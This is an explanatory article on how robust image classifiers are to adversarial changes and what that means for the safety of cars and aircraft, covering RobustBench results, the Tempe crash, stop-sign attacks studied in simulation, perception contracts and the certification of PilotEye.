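RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack result unless another attack has found more failures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) rechecked four strong ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the best results of ordinary classifiers for comparison. The table combines these sources with De Palma's list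 of certified results, which includes SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network.

| Pictures and largest change | Result | Year | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best ordinary classifier (Bunzel) | 2020 | 99.5% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best under attack (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest proved share (SortNet) | 2022 | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
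| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified training (De Palma) | 2026 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet | Best ordinary classifier (Bunzel) | 2022 | 91.0% | – | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L transformer (Reznik and colleagues) | 2026 | 79.7% | 62.3% | – |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | Certified training (De Palma) | 2026 | 28.2% | 17.9% | 14.0% |

A dash means the source gives no figure. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack has risen since 2018, when Madry and colleagues' network reached 44.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the leading network on RobustBench reaches only 42.7%.

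On CIFAR-10, the best network withstands attack on 73.7% of pictures, but the highest share proved to withstand attack is 40.4%, achieved by SortNet, a different network with much lower ordinary accuracy. Training on extra generated pictures can raise SortNet's result further. For ImageNet, De Palma's comparison covers only shrunken photographs and changes of one brightness step, so it has no proved figure comparable to the 62.3%.

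The 62.3% figure has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. It is probably not the record, since *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports new ImageNet records from training very large networks on web-scale data.

Small differences at the top of the leaderboard mean little. An addition called MeanSparse appeared to raise the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 75.3%, but the figure fell to 73.1% when testers computed the attack's gradient with a smoother operation in place of the added one.

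### Does accuracy have to fall?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and stable. In one version, each example has a label of +1 or −1, and its first input equals the label 95% of the time. The other 10,000 inputs are each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

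An attacker who may change every input by 0.06 can move all those means from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The first input is too large to flip this way, so a classifier that uses only that input stays 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered examples can have at most 19% accuracy under this attack, however much training data it has.

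Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real pictures are not like this. The closest CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes differ by about 54 brightness steps in L-infinity. If a classifier gave every input the label of the nearest real picture, changing a picture by 8 steps could never change its label, because the altered picture would still be closest to one from its own class. They therefore blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods.

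Their argument shows that a stable and accurate classifier exists, but not that anyone can train one. The nearest-picture rule is perfect only if the classifier already has every picture it will have to label. With only the training pictures, it often mislabels new ones.

Results from larger training sets support Yang and colleagues in part. RobustBench lists three adversarially trained networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16:

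| Training pictures | Year | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| With extra data | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With 50 million generated pictures | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Accuracy and stability rose together, so at least part of the earlier loss came from a lack of data. The training method also changed between 2020 and 2023, but the first two networks come from the same paper.

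Most of the accuracy loss remains, however. Bunzel compared 184 defended networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the defended networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two were more accurate than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

These averages include networks from as early as 2018, so they may overstate how much accuracy current methods lose. But many defended networks had extra training images, and the ImageNet comparison uses ordinary networks trained with an older method, both of which make the loss look smaller. The evidence suggests that better data and training can reduce the loss of accuracy considerably, but nobody has yet eliminated it on a difficult dataset.

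### How much would more computing help?

To find out how far larger networks and more data could take adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures. They fitted the results with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants to be estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. In their version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. With realistic pictures, a developer gets the most from a computing budget by increasing N and D at roughly the same rate.

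This helped them build the network that leads the CIFAR-10 table, using 300 million generated pictures and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. But the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre chips. That estimate extrapolates to a billion times the computation of their largest run, and a better training method would change it.

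The 90% limit may come partly from the test itself. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would also score only about 90% on the full attacked test set, because the attack changes about a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. If so, about two in five of the network's errors under attack are on such pictures, and a network could score 100% only by giving some pictures labels that people consider wrong.

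This also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument. Real pictures of different classes are far apart, but a person may see a different object after a change of only 8 steps, and the nearest-picture rule would still give the old label.

Bartoldson and colleagues' network has led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard since 2024, but the leaderboard has no entries from after that year. Lipschitz-bounded networks have continued to improve with size. In *LipNeXt*, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0% at an L2 radius of 1, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement.

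### Does training against one kind of change help with others?

Training against one perturbation set does not guarantee stability against changes outside it. For example, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows a much larger change to a single value than an L-infinity limit of 8/255. De Palma warns that certified accuracy for one kind of change does not generally hold for other kinds, or even for the same kind on images that differ greatly from the training data.

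Training against one kind of change can still give some stability against others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) trained networks against L-infinity changes only. Small modifications to the architecture and training, mainly to how the network first processes the picture, improved stability under these changes, and improved it even more under L1 and L2 attacks, which the networks had not trained on. Transfer to weather is less reliable, as the earlier results on fog showed. A developer can train against several perturbation sets at once by attacking within each and using the worst result, but every added set increases the computation needed for training.

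Stability under small changes also does not make a network judge unfamiliar pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, for example one answering "lion" and the other "race car". They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another network. The forced choice partly explains this result, because a person had to agree with exactly one of the two networks on each picture.

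A fairer test covered 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

### How do these figures compare with a safety target?

Under guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 26.3% of attacked pictures. Even with an error rate of 1%, a classifier labelling 30 camera frames per second would give 1,080 wrong labels an hour.

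Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if an attack finds at least one change that makes the classifier mislabel it, however unlikely that change is in operation. A safety target instead limits the aircraft's hourly failure rate, and a single wrong label may have no effect on the aircraft.

A developer could connect robust accuracy to the target by estimating how often the harmful changes occur. Suppose, very cautiously, that every wrong label causes a catastrophe, and that 26.3% of the camera's 108,000 pictures an hour are vulnerable. To meet the target, the chance of a harmful change to a vulnerable picture would have to be below about 4 in 100 trillion. If better training cut the vulnerable share to 2.6%, the permitted chance would rise only tenfold. Without an attacker, the safety argument would therefore depend much more on how rare the harmful changes are than on robust accuracy.

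Training a classifier for stability can increase its errors on unaltered pictures, which occur even without an attacker. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classifies 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and none under attack. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture classifies 92.4% correctly when they are unaltered and 67.3% under attack. If all errors count equally, the second network makes fewer mistakes only when an attacker alters more than about 3.4% of the pictures.

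## When does an unstable classifier make a vehicle or aircraft unsafe?

A single wrong label usually has no effect on a vehicle, because other software controls how the vehicle responds. A wrong label causes harm only if that software acts on it and nothing corrects the mistake in time. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated test car killed a pedestrian.

### The Tempe crash

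On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the system recorded as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
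|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

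The sensors detected the pedestrian the whole time. But whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

The car could still have stopped 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was nearly 50 metres away, judging by its recorded speeds. Under the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it needed about 42 metres to stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system detected an emergency, only about 22 metres were left.

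The system then did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and the designers had not allowed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

The crash is only partly a case of classifier instability. The changing labels came from radar and lidar, not from a camera, and nobody had attacked the system. A stable label might not have saved the pedestrian. The software predicted that an object labeled "other" would stay still and that a vehicle would follow its lane, and its designers had not considered people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, which makes label changes less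 harmful but no less frequent.

The NTSB named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

### When a fooled detector does not fool the car

Most research on physical attacks measures how often a detector misses an object. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether those misses would make a car run a stop sign. They printed stop signs with patterns from three published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed each sign at each distance. They then simulated a car with a complete driving system, including a tracker, a planner and controls, driving towards a stop sign,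 and deleted detections of the sign at the measured rates.

The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of cases on average, but the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The patterns worked best at long range. By the time the car had to brake, the detectors had found the sign often enough for the tracker to store it. For example, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

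The detector figures also overstate the attacks' effect. The highest, 71.2% for YOLOv2, includes all distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never detected an unaltered sign either. An ordinary stop sign would score about 66% on the same measure.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which a missed sign affects braking. They weighted each apparent size of the sign by how long the sign appears at that size on camera.

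| Detector | Speed (mph) | Sign hidden, original | Stop line crossed, original | Sign hidden, redesigned | Stop line crossed, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 100% |

Each crossing rate comes from ten simulated runs. With YOLOv5, hiding the sign 1.5 times as often raised the crossing rate at 35 miles per hour from 0% to 100%. A detector's average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger to the car.

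Even the original attacks succeeded under some conditions. With gentler braking or different tracker settings, the original YOLOv5 attack made the car cross the line in 18% of runs on average. When a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt replaced the stop sign as the target, the original attack led to a collision in about 47% of runs and the redesigned one in about 82%. The driving system therefore protected only against attacks that worked at the wrong distances.

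### What can absorb a flip?

A tracker links detections from successive frames into one object. The trackers in this study started a track after 3 or 4 consecutive detections and deleted it after 5, 6 or 40 consecutive misses, depending on the settings. At 20 frames a second, a limit of 40 keeps a real sign tracked through two seconds of missed detections, but it also keeps a false object for two seconds. Some commercial sign readers retain signs in a similar way, which helped them resist stickers in the tests described earlier.

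Later stages of the driving software can also make an error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors and traced how each error would pass through the software. One attack shines laser pulses at a lidar to make it detect a car that does not exist. Attackers have difficulty making the false car appear within 5 metres, close enough to cause emergency braking directly. But if they make a more distant false car move, the tracker stores it, and the prediction software extends its movement into the real car's path. The planner may then brake hard to avoid the false car.

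Other sensors help if they fail for different reasons. A printed pattern can fool a camera, but it does not change the distance a radar measures. The software still has to choose which reading to use when the sensors disagree. Uber's system combined cameras, radar and lidar, and its labels still flipped. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) says existing sensor combinations weaken its attack but do not eliminate it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites physical attacks designed to fool several sensors at once.

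A runtime monitor can raise an alarm when an output looks implausible. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), two simulated cars shared sensor data, and one of them falsified its position by up to half a metre, which was enough to make a stopped vehicle seem to be outside the other car's lane. In the worst case, the deceived car was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before a collision. A monitor detected the false data in all 22 runs, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 13%. An attacker who knows how a monitor works can also often evade it, as Tramèr and colleagues showed for image classifiers.

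An alarm is useful only if the vehicle or aircraft can then do something safe. One option is to switch to a simpler backup controller, without a neural network, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The Volvo in Tempe came with one, an emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off while its own software was driving. A backup controller can often stop a car in its lane, but an aircraft on final approach cannot stop, so its backup has to be able to make it climb away without using the camera.

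The last safeguard is often a person watching the automation, but a safety argument can depend less on that person as the automation becomes more reliable. The operator in Tempe spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards a phone, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

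### Why random-failure calculations do not carry over

Engineers often estimate the risk of several things going wrong together by multiplying their probabilities. This is valid only if the failures are independent.

Suppose a detector misses an object in 1% of frames, and the tracker drops the object after six consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is one in a trillion, so at 20 frames a second the tracker would lose the object about once in 14 million hours. If the detector still misses the object in 1% of frames, but always for a full second at a time, the tracker would lose it 36 times an hour.

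Real misses are closer to the second case, because successive frames show nearly the same scene to the same network. If glare hides a sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next. Crafted patterns can also cause persistent errors, as the patches that Fernandez and colleagues tested in simulation did. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* describes a fixed pattern that uses the changing viewing angle as a car approaches. The pattern makes an object's estimated position drift smoothly from frame to frame. The tracker treats this drift as real movement, and the car brakes unnecessarily.

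The simulation by Wang and colleagues deleted detections at random, so it treated the frames in each stretch of road as independent. If a sticker hides a sign in a random 60% of frames, a run of six frames has a 4.7% chance of containing no detection. If the sticker instead hides the sign for the whole stretch on 60% of approaches, that chance is 60%. The zeros in their results may therefore understate the risk.

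Installing a second network helps less if both networks tend to misread the same pictures. Suppose each network misreads one runway picture in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one picture in a million. If each network also misreads a tenth of the pictures the other misreads, both are wrong on about one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Safety engineers call this kind of shared error common-cause failure.

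Image networks often share errors, as the tests with unusual poses and the NIST road test showed. A developer who claims a benefit from redundancy should measure how often the networks fail on the same picture, because a different architecture or training set is not enough evidence that they fail independently.

An attacker can also choose when the failure occurs. Suppose a car misses one stop sign in 1,000, and another vehicle is crossing at one junction visit in 100. If these events are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 visits. An attacker would put a sticker that makes the car miss the sign at a busy junction, so neither rate would limit the risk. Engineers cannot measure the probability of an attack in a laboratory, because it is not a property of the car.

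### How wrong may perception be before control fails?

A closed-loop analysis follows the cycle in which the camera's picture leads to an action, the action moves the vehicle, and the movement changes the next picture. One way to test this cycle is to skip the camera and feed errors straight into the planner. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes this because very different attacks produce the same few errors, such as a false object, a missing object or an object in the wrong place. A tester can then find which errors lead to a crash without modelling their causes, but the test does not show how often those errors occur.

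A perception contract turns the question around and states which errors the vehicle can tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a rule M that gives a set of acceptable perception outputs M(x) for each true state x, such as a vehicle's position. Let R be a set of safe states. The contract has to meet two conditions for every x in R:

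- The network's output always lies in M(x), in every environment the contract covers.
- If the controller acts on any output in M(x), the vehicle's next state is still in R.

Take an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. Let x be its distance to the right of the line in metres, and y the distance that a network estimates from a camera picture. At each step, the controller moves the aircraft back by half the estimated distance, so its next position is

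x − 0.5y.

If the aircraft is safe within 4 metres of the line on either side, it stays safe as long as the estimate y lies between 2x − 8 and 2x + 8. On the centre line, the estimate can be off by up to 8 metres. At 4 metres to the right, any estimate from 0 to 16 is acceptable, but an estimate of −1 would send the aircraft to 4.5 metres, outside the safe range. Near the edge, an estimate that places the aircraft on the wrong side of the line is dangerous even if the error is small compared with those allowed elsewhere.

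A uniform stability requirement does not make this distinction, so one that limits every estimate to an error of 3 metres is stricter than necessary for this controller. A developer could use the contract to decide where a tight proof is worth the computing time. The verification problems for taxiing aircraft described earlier limit the steering output over a range of positions, but a closed-loop analysis must also show where that steering takes the aircraft over many steps.

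Boeing's TaxiNet, a research network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera pictures, is a common test case for such methods. Some analyses replace the camera and network with a table of how often each error occurs at each position, then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Miao and colleagues cite similar probabilistic work on vision-based taxiing that calculates what perception must achieve for the aircraft to stay safe. These calculations are practical because they avoid reasoning about every pixel. But an analysis that draws errors from the table independently at each step can underestimate the danger from a reflection that misleads the network for several seconds.

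Other researchers have used contracts to verify a lane-keeping system, a drone landing and drones flying in formation. They proved that the vehicle stays safe if the network satisfies the contract, but they had to rely on testing to check that it does.

Miao and colleagues use the contract while the vehicle is moving. The vehicle's true state is unknown, so their program computes the set of states that could have produced the network's output. It then acts as if the most dangerous of those states were true. Suppose the network estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, but in fog it can give this estimate at true distances from 18 to 33 metres. The controller brakes as if the distance were 18 metres.

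They tested the method in a driving simulator on 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect information about the surroundings, the car was safe in every scenario. With two neural networks providing the information, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, but in none of the others. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the time to finish by only 2.8% on average, so the car was not simply driving very slowly.

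In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the set the program calculated. The program learns these sets from data, and on new test data they contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. The theorem behind the method guarantees safety only if the set always contains the true state. The data also came from ordinary simulated driving, so a crafted pattern could cause errors that don't appear in it.

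### A traffic detector seeks approval

PilotEye, from the US avionics company Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean, is a traffic detector for small aircraft. A neural network looks for other aircraft in pictures from three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side, and warns the pilot. It could be one of the first safety-critical products with a neural network to receive civil aviation approval.

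In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type (AIN, 2022). It also arranged for EASA to work on its own approval at the same time. According to Daedalean's roadmap, both agencies issued documents in April 2022 on how to handle the project's novel issues. The regulator usually then carries out four audits, which cover the plans, the development, the verification and the final product. Most evidence on stability would belong to the verification audit.

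The expected approval date has moved repeatedly. The roadmap gave 2023. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* later reported a target of late 2024 or early 2025. By mid-2025 the target was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*. In October 2025, the US pilots' association AOPA reported in *Daedalean PilotEye* that the product had passed two of the four audits and that the third was to begin that summer.

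The defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026. In its announcement, Destinus (2026) promises further civil work but writes mostly about drones, interceptors and missiles. It calls Daedalean's technology "certified" without naming any approval. No approval of PilotEye appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

The companies made the project easier by limiting what the product does. Hughes, writing in Aerospace Testing International, reports that the product falls under EASA's Level 1, AI that assists a person. The companies are seeking approval at DAL C, the highest level the draft industry standard allows. If the network misses a glider, the pilot may still see it. Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company's detector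 also receives radio signals from aircraft that broadcast their position.

These safeguards are incomplete. Radio signals cannot reveal a glider without a transmitter, which is the kind of traffic the camera is most useful for detecting. Pilots may also look outside less often once they trust the detector, much as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. A safety argument that relies on the pilot would need evidence of how pilots behave after months of using the detector.

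Gouverneur told AOPA that the system is always predictable because its network does not learn in flight and gives the same output for the same input. These properties make tests repeatable, but they do not make the network stable when the pictures differ slightly, and a camera in flight almost never takes the same picture twice.

Daedalean's roadmap also included a later version at DAL B that could land the aircraft by itself in an emergency. In such an emergency, the pilot, who is the main safeguard for the traffic detector, might be unable to take over.

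### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Some people want developers to show that the model itself is stable in the worst case. EASA's stability objective, LM-12, is close to this position, although it does not require proof against crafted changes. The best argument for this position is that every other safeguard depends on assumptions about the errors. Trackers rely on errors being brief, redundant networks rely on their errors being different, and a learned contract relies on new errors resembling past ones. A proof of stability needs none of these assumptions inside its perturbation set. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", which supports examining the model directly.

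Stability proofs for camera networks cover changes of a few brightness steps, while fog, stickers and pedestrians with bicycles change pictures far more. Training a network so that its stability can be proved can also make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. A developer might accept more everyday errors to prevent label changes that the tracker would have tolerated anyway.

Others argue that safety depends on the system around the classifier. The NTSB found that the danger from known limitations in the driving system of Uber's test car depended on the safeguards around that system. Aircraft makers already build dependable systems from parts that can fail. If engineers can show that an aircraft stays safe whatever a network outputs at any time, they don't need to prove anything about the network's stability.

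A backup works well when it can do the network's job, but then the network may not be needed. If only the network can recognise a runway without radio guidance, a backup can abandon the landing but cannot complete it. Tests of the architecture also have to include errors that last and errors that several components share. The car that Wang and colleagues tested looked safe until they designed attacks for the whole system.

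A third view is that crafted inputs are a security matter and should stay out of the safety assessment. Without an attacker, the exact pattern that flips a label may never occur, and engineers can't assign a failure rate to an attacker's intentions. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply cover it. On this view, safety engineers would concentrate on weather, sensor faults and unusual scenes, which already cause harm.

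Security teams cannot control access to every sign and wall that a camera might see. A covered sign also misleads human drivers, so someone is likely to report it, but a sticker that people ignore could stay in place for weeks. The security team would probably have to ask for the same protections the safety team would, such as a second kind of sensor or a lower approach speed.

The amount of evidence required about a model should depend on what happens when it is wrong. If a traffic detector advises an alert pilot, safety can rest mostly on the design of the overall system, provided the pilot keeps looking outside. In an emergency landing with an incapacitated pilot, the network may be the only way to find the runway, and there may be no time for a second approach. The developer would then need much stronger evidence about the network, including how long its errors last and whether other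 onboard systems fail at the same time.
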